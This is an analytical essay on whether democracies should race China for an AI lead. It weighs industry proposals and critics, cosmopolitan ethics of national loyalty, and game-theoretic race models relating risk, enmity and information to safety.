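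*The Adolescence of Technology* makes the trustee version more explicit. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI and have no say in what it does. He also ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei would therefore have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

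By June 2026 the proposed entente had become a coalition with membership requirements. Members would defend one another and share AI's benefits, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join.

A court can normally hold trustees to account if they abuse their position, but nobody could do the same to the coalition. People in China or Kenya could not vote its leaders out, and Amodei would leave every member with full authority over its own affairs. He does not say who would act if the United States itself broke the rules, although he ranks democracies as the second most serious threat.

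Anthropic's May paper is harder to classify. It mentions humanity and the welfare of people living under authoritarian governments, but its policy goal is to protect "the national security interests of the US and other democracies". In its favourable scenario, every leading AI developer is American. That may be only a forecast, but concern for democracies as a group would give no reason to prefer American developers to those in other democracies.

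So one company used the language of all three versions between December 2025 and June 2026. These statements may still be consistent, since speakers fit their wording to their audience.

### Whether anyone could win the race

In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides would lose if either one finished it. His reason is that developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it.

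If Tegmark is right about control, the national version of the argument fails along with the other two, because the winner's citizens would be in as much danger as anyone. Leonard Dung and a co-author reach a similar conclusion about self-interest in *Against Racing to AGI*, arguing that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the racer would gain and neglect the alternatives.

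People who want democracies to stay ahead can reply that refusing to race does not help if China builds AGI anyway. Tegmark answers that China has its own reasons not to build a machine it cannot control. Governments regulate medicines and aircraft to protect their own people, and they could regulate AI for the same reason. Under his plan, each country would allow "tool AI", systems that people can control, and would forbid AGI until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. The two governments would not have to trust each other at the start, but China's leaders would have to share Tegmark's view of the danger, or at least fear AGI more than they want it.

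Amodei disagrees with Tegmark about how hard AI is to control. *The Adolescence of Technology* treats AI systems with harmful goals as a real risk, but rejects theoretical arguments that they are inevitable or even probable. If making AI safe takes six more months of work, a two-year lead would be very valuable. Tegmark thinks humanity might need to wait a couple of decades, which is longer than any lead Amodei considers possible. Most of their disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

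Tegmark's criticism fits the strategy Amodei backed in 2024 better than the proposals he made later. The 2024 strategy called for "scaling quickly", which Tegmark read as racing to AGI. In 2026 Amodei put more weight on slowing China down and on government tests that could block dangerous models. Both now want a regulator that can refuse approval. Tegmark's standard is much stricter and would apply to developing potentially uncontrollable AGI, while Amodei's tests would decide whether a company could release a model.

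### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's defensive measures look to another state like preparations for attack. The other state responds with measures of its own, and both can end up less safe although neither wanted a war. The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, first published in Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for ignoring this problem and for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The first criticism is serious, but the second is too simple, given where Amodei ranks democracies among the threats.

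Chinese officials who read these proposals would find a plan for military superiority over their country, a plan to isolate it and speculation about destroying its nuclear deterrent. They might reasonably conclude that China needed to build AI faster. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, to selected partners. The company quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote in response that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark as evidence of the American lead's value, but it also shows that the lead looks threatening from China.

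Such officials would see little difference between an American lead meant to protect humanity and one meant to protect only America, because they can count chips and drones but have no way to check Washington's motives.

The best reply is that China was competing before anyone tried to hold it back. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes for building a domestic chip industry years before the American export controls. If China's leaders want to be first in any case, American restraint would not reassure them and might let them win. The evidence that they do is reasonably good for chips but weaker for superintelligence, since a government can want its own chip industry for many reasons.

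Supporters also say they would share the benefits with China. Amodei told Schneider that American companies could let Chinese users rent AI for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking requests about weapons. The plan was to negotiate an international system from a position of strength, not to "crush our adversaries." Sharing would make the lead less threatening, but China would then depend on services that Washington could cut off.

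Timing is a greater difficulty for Aschenbrenner's deal, which America would offer only once it was clearly going to win. Just before that point, China would have the most to gain from attacking American data centres. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially. Once America was clearly winning, China would have little but America's word that it would keep the deal. An earlier offer would be more credible because China would still have something to bargain with, but America would have to make it before its lead was secure.

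### What the lead consists of and how long it lasts

Anthropic lists four ways in which countries compete to be ahead in AI: building the most capable models, putting AI to use at home, selling it abroad and staying politically stable while the economy changes. It considers model capability the most important, but warns that China could gain the advantage with slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster.

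The American lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. According to figures Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, using chips in foreign data centres and training their models on the answers of American models (distillation).

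In the 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner expected a close race for different reasons, suggesting that China could probably make enough chips of adequate quality, build power stations faster than America and steal the key research ideas. The forecast that China could keep up has held so far, but the chip shortage has been worse than Aschenbrenner expected.

If Chinese developers stay close partly by copying American models, slower progress in America would give them less to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that American companies could coordinate a slowdown and perhaps keep their lead. Its author calls this speculation, but it is plausible. If it is right, America does not need a two-year lead before it can be careful. How well a slowdown would work depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured well.

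Supporters also disagree about how long a lead would matter. Amodei told Schneider that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If AI systems can build better AI systems, whoever is ahead at that point might keep the lead permanently. But Anthropic's May paper rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and predicts a continuing contest.

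If a short lead could become permanent, the argument's second premise is strong, but China would have every reason to act desperately before it lost. China has less reason to panic if the contest never ends, but then a temporary American lead cannot protect anyone from Chinese AI for long, and would be worth having mainly for the safety work and negotiations it made possible.

### Commercial interests

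Many of the people who make this argument would gain if it succeeded. Anthropic asks the US government to restrict Chinese competitors' access to chips, deter them from copying its models and promote American AI abroad. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen had used the Chinese threat to argue against safety regulation.

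Tegmark raises the same suspicion about the entente, noting that tobacco and oil companies also produced creative arguments against regulation. But Anthropic's record does not fit that pattern well. It has asked for binding safety tests that would apply to its own models. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it also stopped selling to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. It presumably lost some customers as a result. A company's principles and interests can favor the same policy, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each influences its decisions.

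A financial interest doesn't make an argument false, and Pottinger, who chairs the China programme at a Washington think tank, supports an American lead without running an AI company. But Anthropic's interest does justify closer scrutiny of how it handles evidence. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of treating its beliefs as religious doctrine and refusing to consider evidence against them. The accusation is partly unfair, because the May paper does answer some objections to export controls. But when Chinese executives complain about the controls, Anthropic takes this as proof that the controls work, and when Chinese officials call them futile, it suspects an attempt to influence American policymakers. Both readings may be correct, but if Anthropic interprets Chinese statements this way, almost nothing anyone in China says could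 count against the policy.

Readers can check some of the premises without relying on Anthropic. Independent analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes, and government testers can measure how often a Chinese model complies with dangerous requests. The claim that nobody can stop powerful AI is much harder to check. Anthropic also needs this claim most, because a company that fears the technology would struggle to justify building it if governments could stop everyone from building it.

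## Whether one person can hold both loyalties

Amodei's trustee version of the democratic lead assumes that someone can serve a group of countries and all of humanity at once. Moral philosophers debated whether this is possible long before AI safety became a concern, and several well-known cosmopolitans have concluded that a person can hold both loyalties up to a point. They disagree about where national duties come from, and so about how far they go.

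### Strict and moderate cosmopolitanism

Pogge's survey *Cosmopolitanism* lists four commitments that moral cosmopolitans share. First, they hold that individual people's welfare is what ultimately matters, so nations matter only because of their members. Second, each person's fate counts equally. Third, this applies to every human being. Fourth, everyone has to care about all of these people, not just their compatriots. These commitments don't require a world government, and Mikalsen (2019) sees no necessary conflict between them and a legal order of sovereign states.

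Strict cosmopolitans think people should show equal concern for everyone in everything they do. Singer (2004) holds that people have as great an obligation to help a stranger as to help a neighbour's child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), the ancient Stoics thought a good person should at least consider moving abroad to serve people there. On the strict view, someone considering such a move has no extra reason to serve compatriots. A strict cosmopolitan could still advise the American government on AI, but only while they could do more good in Washington than in London or Nairobi.

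Pogge calls strict cosmopolitanism a "non-starter" as a guide to all conduct, because people need to be free to favour their friends and family, and states need to be free to favour their own members. One way to moderate it is to make concern for humanity one goal among several. Pogge thinks this leaves very little of cosmopolitanism, since someone can have that goal and let other goals outweigh it every time.

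Pogge would rather require fully equal concern, but in fewer decisions. He argues that people who help design international institutions must set aside their national loyalties, as a judge must set aside friendships in court. They must also take equal care not to violate anyone's human rights. A person may be much more willing to help a compatriot than a foreigner, but may not take bigger drink-driving risks abroad just because only foreigners are in danger there.

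In *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, Steinhoff replies that this restricted version fails for much the same reasons as the strict one. A treaty negotiator might ask why a state that is allowed to favour its citizens in everything else must stop doing so when it negotiates. This matters for AI advisers because much of their work is designing treaties and other international rules.

Martha Nussbaum first defended a strict view and later a moderate one. In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum (1994) argued that a person's first allegiance should be to humanity. She allowed extra care for one's own country and children, but mainly on the grounds that everyone does better that way. In *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum (2008) no longer believed that special duties must come from universal ones. Reading the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius had persuaded her that life without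 particular attachments would be empty for most people. She now thought people should accept some strong duties to humanity as limits, and then ask how far they may devote themselves to the people and places they love.

In 1994, Nussbaum implied that people who favour their own must either be doing it for humanity's benefit or think their own people are worth more. Samuel Scheffler objected to this choice. In *Conceptions of cosmopolitanism*, Scheffler (1999) argued that the more plausible versions of cosmopolitanism differ from the less plausible ones in how they treat particular relationships. *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (Abizadeh and Gilabert, 2008) sets out his later argument that I can have a reason to help a friend simply because we are friends, without thinking that my friend is worth more than anyone else.

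Scheffler concludes that equality and loyalty are separate values and that people have to balance them. Abizadeh and Gilabert accept that friendship is valuable for its own sake, but argue that it creates duties only if it meets certain moral conditions. For example, two people whose relationship exists to abuse others do not acquire a duty to help each other do it.

### National ties as a basic source of duty

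Fellow citizens are mostly strangers, so national loyalty is harder to argue for than friendship. David Miller, a British political theorist, defends the view that people can owe more to their compatriots simply because they are compatriots. Replying to Miller in *Cosmopolitanism*, Pogge (2002) conceded that a strong cosmopolitanism implausibly cuts back such duties and that a weak one is not distinctive, but argued that some views in between avoid both problems.

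Appiah (2005), in *The Ethics of Identity*, distinguishes moral obligations, which people owe to everyone, from ethical obligations, which come from the relationships and identities that make up a particular life, such as being someone's son or a citizen of Ghana. Boston Review's *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans* draws a similar distinction, treating cosmopolitanism as a moral principle and patriotism as part of how people see themselves. If this is right, a person can hold both loyalties without contradiction, though the two may still support different actions.

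Appiah admits that the argument from friendship does not apply directly to nations. The nationalist's partiality "may be thicker than water, but it is thinner than blood." In a 1994 essay, Nussbaum asked why Americans should regard people from China as fellows once they live in the United States but not while they live in China. Boston Review's *Why Democracy Needs Patriotism* partly answers this by arguing that free societies depend on their citizens' willing support and so need them to identify strongly with their country.

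Nussbaum argued similarly in 2008 that democratic nation-states give people a say in the laws they live under, and that these states can't remain stable unless their citizens feel some attachment to them. This gives Kenyans as much reason to be loyal to Kenya as it gives Americans to be loyal to America, so it supports a country's survival and self-government but not its superiority over other countries.

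Appiah denies that moral obligations always come first. Most people would not condemn an architect who breaks a lunch date and the speed limit to deliver a winning design on time. But Appiah also says that large enough moral concerns rule out some ethical obligations. A patriot who accepts this can put compatriots first in many decisions, but not all.

### Goodin's assigned duties

Goodin (1988) began *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* by arguing that the law often required governments to treat foreigners better than their own citizens, although people usually assume that governments should do the opposite. A government could dam a river even if this hurt its own citizens downstream, but not if it hurt foreigners across a border. American law capped the liability of a nuclear reactor's operator at $560 million, but international law would not have recognised that cap for Canadian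 victims if an accident at a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada.

Compatriots have a stronger claim to be helped, but foreigners often have a stronger claim not to be harmed, so shared nationality does not simply strengthen every duty.

A country might instead be like a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Foreigners do not get the benefits, so the club has no right to impose the burdens on them. This fits the examples, but Goodin pointed out that countries do not base membership on contribution. Many refuse full membership to guest workers who have contributed for years, yet they rightly keep citizens with severe disabilities who can never contribute as much as they receive.

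Goodin argued that duties to compatriots are general duties divided among states. If hundreds of people on a beach all swim out to save one person, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with their own doctor than with a few minutes from every doctor on the staff, and their doctor does not think they are worth more than other patients. In the same way, each state looks after its own citizens because people are safer when someone in particular is responsible for them.

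On this account, a state's special duty to its citizens gets all its moral force from the duty that everyone has to everyone, so it cannot justify overriding that duty. A doctor may treat their own patients first, but may not take oxygen from another ward to do it. If people have no state to protect them, or their state cannot or will not do so, all states share the responsibility. Goodin thought responsibilities were so badly divided among states that it was often wrong to put compatriots first.

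Scheffler's view implies that Goodin leaves something out, since a mother who cared for her child only because the world had given her the job would be missing the point of being a mother. This objection is serious for families but has less force against Goodin's account of officials, who, like lifeguards, take on a role and can resign from it. Miller complained that the scheme would put badly-off people in charge of the badly-off and well-off people in charge of the well-off. Goodin replied that this was a reason to change the borders or share out resources, which the scheme itself supported.

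Under Goodin's argument, an official may put the nation first in most things. An American official may spend public money on American hospitals, or test AI models for attacks on the American power grid before testing for attacks on other countries' grids, but may not expose foreigners to grave risk for national gain. Pogge would agree because he thinks people must take equal care not to violate anyone's rights, and Nussbaum would agree because she thinks strong duties to humanity limit what patriots may do. Appiah's view supports the same limit when the moral stakes are high enough. These philosophers explain national duties so differently that the limit does not seem to depend on any one theory.

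None of them says exactly how large a risk must be to count as grave, though almost everything a government does puts some foreigner at slight risk.

Goodin's examples also suggest that a government may sometimes have more freedom to risk its own citizens' lives than foreigners'. American citizens would share in the gains from superintelligence and could vote out a president who took too many risks to get it. The president would owe a better justification to Kenyans, who could not vote in American elections.

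### Three ways the loyalties can fit together

The interests of the nation and of humanity sometimes coincide. An American adviser who works to prevent human extinction, for example, serves both. The interests differ when a danger would largely spare the adviser's own country, such as a cyberattack on hospitals in poorer countries, or when everyone shares a risk but one country would get most of the reward for taking it. Even advisers who want to remove the same danger may disagree about whose companies should bear the cost.

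One loyalty can also be a means to the other. A lead held in trust is supposed to serve humanity through the nation. Giuseppe Mazzini, a nineteenth-century Italian nationalist whom Nussbaum discusses, thought patriotism could teach selfish people to care about something larger than themselves, and eventually about everyone. Serving humanity can also be a means of serving the nation, as when an adviser supports safety standards abroad because they make the adviser's own country safer.

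This arrangement lasts only as long as the means works, so a trustee would have to give up a lead that made war more likely and protected nobody. Pogge calls approval of loyalties on such grounds "precariously contingent". Someone who has worked for an American lead for ten years may also come to want it for its own sake. Trustees can guard against this by saying in advance what would make them give up the lead.

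Goodin's argument partly supports the trustees. If China's government used AI to repress its own people, it would be failing to protect them, and they would become the responsibility of all states together. But this would not make the United States their guardian or allow it to take risks on their behalf. Goodin considered the similar case of a poor country that volunteers to become a rich country's colony. This would be acceptable only if the poor country's people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really acted for their good.

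Finally, national loyalty can be nested within loyalty to humanity, so that a person serves the nation for its own sake, but only within limits that protect everyone else. Unlike a trustee, this person doesn't have to show that an American policy helps Kenyans, but the policy must not seriously wrong them. Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, proposed a political version, in which both government authority and patriotic feeling would be spread over nested territorial units.

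Nested loyalty fails when the nation asks for something outside the limits set by loyalty to humanity. The person must then either refuse or admit that the nation always came first. It can also fail less visibly, if the limits are so vague that no policy ever seems to cross them.

Some kinds of patriotism make it easier to refuse to endanger foreigners. In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) distinguishes "common" nationalism, a special concern for one's own country's survival and success, from "lofty" nationalism, a special concern for its justice. Pogge thinks both have important limits. But a patriot who cares whether the country acts justly could refuse for the country's own sake.

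### When the loyalties cannot fit

A country can have some goods only if others lack them. The United States and China could both be safe from attack, but only one could have military superiority over the other. An American who values superiority for its own sake would want China to lack it even if the two countries shared medicine and cheap energy. A cosmopolitan can support one country's superiority only for its effects on people everywhere. The desire for national standing therefore conflicts with cosmopolitan values more directly than the desire for safety does.

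The loyalties also conflict when a country gains by imposing a grave risk on people who have no say. Sharing the benefits of AI with them would be fairer, but they would still have no say in whether to take the risk, and anyone who died could not be compensated. The country could give outsiders a real vote on the decision, but it would then give up sole control, which is part of what many national-security experts want to keep.

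### A choice between lower risk and a secure lead

Suppose an adviser to the American president has to recommend one of two policies. The first is an agreement with China, which carries an 8% chance that AI kills everyone and gives neither country a lead. The second is to go ahead without an agreement, which carries a 10% chance that AI kills everyone but gives America a secure lead if people survive. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can estimate such risks to within two percentage points.

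With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a two-percentage-point difference in the risk that everyone dies amounts to 164 million expected deaths (the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability). About 7 million of those would be Americans.

A strict cosmopolitan would recommend the agreement unless the lead would do people everywhere more good than the extra risk did harm, as it might if it prevented a worldwide dictatorship. The adviser's nationality would make no difference, but their beliefs about how likely a dictatorship was could determine what they recommended.

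Moderate cosmopolitans could give the American lead some extra weight, but they would probably still recommend the agreement, because 164 million expected deaths is far more than loyalty to compatriots could excuse. If the difference in risk were only one in a billion, or about eight expected deaths, they could reasonably choose the lead. Neither Scheffler nor Nussbaum in her later work offers a formula for the cases in between.

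Pogge would say that an adviser helping to design an international agreement should ignore America's advantage altogether. The adviser could still consider repression abroad, because it violates human rights. On Goodin's account, the government's assigned job is to protect Americans, and the agreement would do that too. Any further benefit Americans got from America's advantage could not justify the extra danger to everyone else.

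Someone who believes national ties are a basic source of duty could give either answer. If they accept Appiah's view that large moral stakes can override such ties, they would choose the agreement. An adviser with purely national values would count only the 7 million American lives and ask whether a secure lead was worth them. They might say yes if they expected China to dominate the United States otherwise, and no if they thought the two countries could live with rough equality.

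A purely national adviser and a strict cosmopolitan would sometimes give the same advice. But even if they agreed on every fact, they would give opposite advice when the lead was worth more than 7 million lives to Americans but less than 164 million to the whole world.

The answer may also depend on who creates the extra risk. If the American project might kill everyone, choosing the lead imposes that risk on the rest of the world. If the risk comes from Chinese developers whom the agreement would have restrained, America is failing to prevent harm rather than causing it. Goodin's examples and Pogge's rule are mainly about causing harm, so they would count much less against the lead in the second case, though a strict cosmopolitan who cares only about outcomes would see no difference. In a real race, each country's project gives the other a reason to hurry, so neither adviser could honestly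 blame all of the extra risk on the other side.

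## How values and beliefs about danger combine into a policy

The adviser choosing between an agreement and a secure lead had to judge how likely each policy was to kill everyone and how much it would matter if a rival got ahead. Mathematical models of AI races represent each judgement as a separate number, so a reader can change one and see whether the advice changes.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute built the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise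 causes a disaster.

Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- its own safe win is worth 1;
- a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e;
- a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it.

Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's safe victory compared with a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

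Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. (When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.) Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because it gets s × 1 rather than s × (1 − e). But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

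s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more enmity or more teams means less safety. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when μ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
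| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's to overtake it. That is worthwhile only if the leader's safety, s, multiplied by the enmity between the teams, e, is greater than Δ, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

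This result supports the claim that a clear lead gives the leader room for safety. But in the same formula, halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also recommend fewer teams, but extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

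Enmity also depends on what the loser gets. Bova and colleagues added a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.8, so that winning is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.2. If the winner gives half of the prize to causes that every team values at 0.6 on the same scale, winning is worth 0.8 and losing safely is worth 0.4. Losing is then worth half as much as winning instead of a fifth, so the teams behave as if enmity were 0.5. Promises to share AI's benefits with rival countries, like those Amodei and Aschenbrenner proposed, could make a race safer in the same way if the rivals believed them.

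### Racing compared with an agreement

The same payoffs can be used to compare two policies. Let d be the chance that a policy ends in disaster, and w the chance that the expert's own side wins if there is no disaster. The policy is then worth:

(1 − d) × (1 − (1 − w) × e)

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding disaster. The second is the average value of a safe outcome, which is 1 minus the product of the chance that a rival wins and the loss if it does.

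Suppose, again only for illustration, that racing carries a 20% chance of disaster and gives the expert's side an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster. An agreement carries a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise gives each side a 50% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.8 − 0.16e and the agreement 0.95 − 0.475e, where e is the expert's enmity. The two are equal when e is about 0.48. An expert with an enmity of 0.2 would prefer the agreement (0.86 against 0.77), while one with an enmity of 0.8 would prefer to race (0.67 against 0.57).

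Now keep everything else the same and change only the danger of racing.

| Chance of disaster from racing | Enmity above which racing is better |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.99 |
| 50% | None between 0 and 1 |

If racing carries a 6% risk, nearly everyone should race, including most people who care only a little about who wins. At 50%, even an expert who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster should prefer the agreement. With these figures, values affect the choice only when the risk is between 5% and about 41%, because everyone should race below that range and nobody should above it.

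This helps explain how retired military leaders and peace campaigners could sign the same call to prohibit superintelligence. If they all thought the danger was extreme, they didn't need to agree about America's place in the world. The same people might disagree sharply if they concluded from new research that the risk was nearer 20%.

Uncertainty tends to bring experts into the middle range. Someone who thinks the risk of racing is equally likely to be 6% or 50% should act as if it were 28%, because the formula depends only on the average. At 28%, the policy changes at an enmity of about 0.7. This expert's policy could therefore depend on their values, which would make almost no difference if they knew which figure was right.

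The choice also depends on how likely the expert thinks their side is to win. If racing gave their side only a 60% chance of winning, the 20% risk would be worth taking only at an enmity above 0.97. But if the expert expected the rival to cheat on the agreement, leaving their own side with a 30% chance of winning, racing would be better at any enmity above 0.30.

*Against Racing to AGI* rejects racing on factual grounds alone. It argues that racing is riskier than its advocates think, partly because of nuclear instability, and this raises d in the formula. It also argues that the winner would gain less than those advocates expect. This lowers e, because a rival's victory is less frightening if the loser can still defend itself.

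Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the example, an official with an enmity of 1 would race at any risk up to 41%. To race at 50%, they would need an enmity above 1.2, meaning that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues left such cases out of their model, but some people might have this preference because they consider permanent tyranny worse than extinction.

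### Why enmity is not nationalism

An American who cares most about America's standing will often set e high, but a cosmopolitan who believes that authoritarian rule would harm people everywhere can set it just as high. Enmity is therefore not a reliable measure of nationalism.

OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, worries that a non-American's preference for an American lead might come from having American friends. OscarD tries to set this bias aside by taking a fairly utilitarian view, which values democracy only for its effects on welfare. The essay tentatively predicts that most people would live fairly well in a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). But OscarD expects that future to miss most of its possible value, because a small group of leaders would hold all the power and society would be worse at discovering better moral ideas. This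 is a reason for a high e that does not depend on loyalty to the United States.

The essay also argues that a Chinese lead would make AI harder to control, since fewer people in China understand the problem and the lead would probably be narrow. This is a claim about the chance of disaster, so it belongs in d. People who say they fear a Chinese victory may have either concern in mind. Better safety research in China would help with the concern about control but do little about the other.

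In the comments, Wei Dai "may actually slightly prefer" a future under the party, which would put e a little below zero. Dai doubts that Western government would survive advanced AI, and says the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also more prominent in the West. A later commenter cited a survey that suggested the opposite about punishment. Dai and OscarD both ask what would be best for everyone, but disagree about what the two governments would do with the power.

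National loyalty can also go with low enmity. An American who trusts the nuclear deterrent to keep the United States independent might regard a Chinese victory as a tolerable setback. A Kenyan loyal only to Kenya might see little difference between an American victory and a Chinese one.

The model also assumes that a team's own victory is the best possible result. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that some people fear the United States could itself use AI to entrench power. For an American who shares that fear, an American victory may be worth much less than 1, and the two countries' victories may be closer in value to each other than either is to a world where nobody dominates.

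Because enmity compares defeat with disaster, it also depends on how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and allows the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, to exceed the whole benefit of winning. If winning is worth 1, a rival's victory 0 and a disaster −C, then enmity on Armstrong and colleagues' scale is 1/(1 + C), which is 0.5 when C is 1 and 0.1 when C is 9. An expert can therefore consider a Chinese victory terrible and still have low enmity, because they think extinction would be far worse. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent is especially likely to think so.

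Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on C, the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, they find four situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", disaster would be so costly that both states pause.
- In "Trust", each state would pause if it expected the other to, but would race if it expected the other to race.
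- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the other races in the hope of overtaking it.
- In "Preemption", both states race although they know that it may end in ruin. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

They conclude that a mutual pause can serve each state's own interests, although they say the conditions for it currently look limited. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, runs the institute that organised the call for a prohibition, but readers can check the mathematics. The argument is weaker when it applies the model to real governments, which act on the danger they perceive. Open letters and polls about AI risk don't show how much Chinese or American leaders fear it.

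*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that racing is the only rational strategy even when everyone shares an existential risk. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and later arrivals gain little. The two papers probably differ more over what states stand to win and lose than over how rational states behave. A government that reads both still has the same questions about C and the winner's advantage.

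### Restraint between rivals who can watch each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, but real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady pace. In their model, there is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

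The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting it. Which of these can last depends on the danger:

- If the danger is low, the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is in between, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.
- If it is high, pacing can sustain itself, but a strategy of always racing cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

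The middle range of danger, measured as a rate of disaster over time, runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. It widens as each firm's progress hurts the other more.

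Within the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with the danger at 0.9, a firm that slowed down for a while as its rival raced on would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, and that small difference is enough to make it race. If it expected the rival to slow down as well, both firms would do better by pacing. Disagreement about whether China would respond to American restraint therefore matters most in this range.

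Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide their progress for a time before they release a model, one of them can race and build a lead before the other notices. At middle levels of danger, pacing usually lasts only if this delay is short enough. When the danger is high enough, pacing can last despite any delay, and when the danger is low, pacing fails even without one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

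This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the two models differ in whether rivals can respond. In the 2013 model, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts its safety, and nobody can respond afterwards. In the 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, which discourages the rival from trying. Openness therefore helps most when the other side can react in time.

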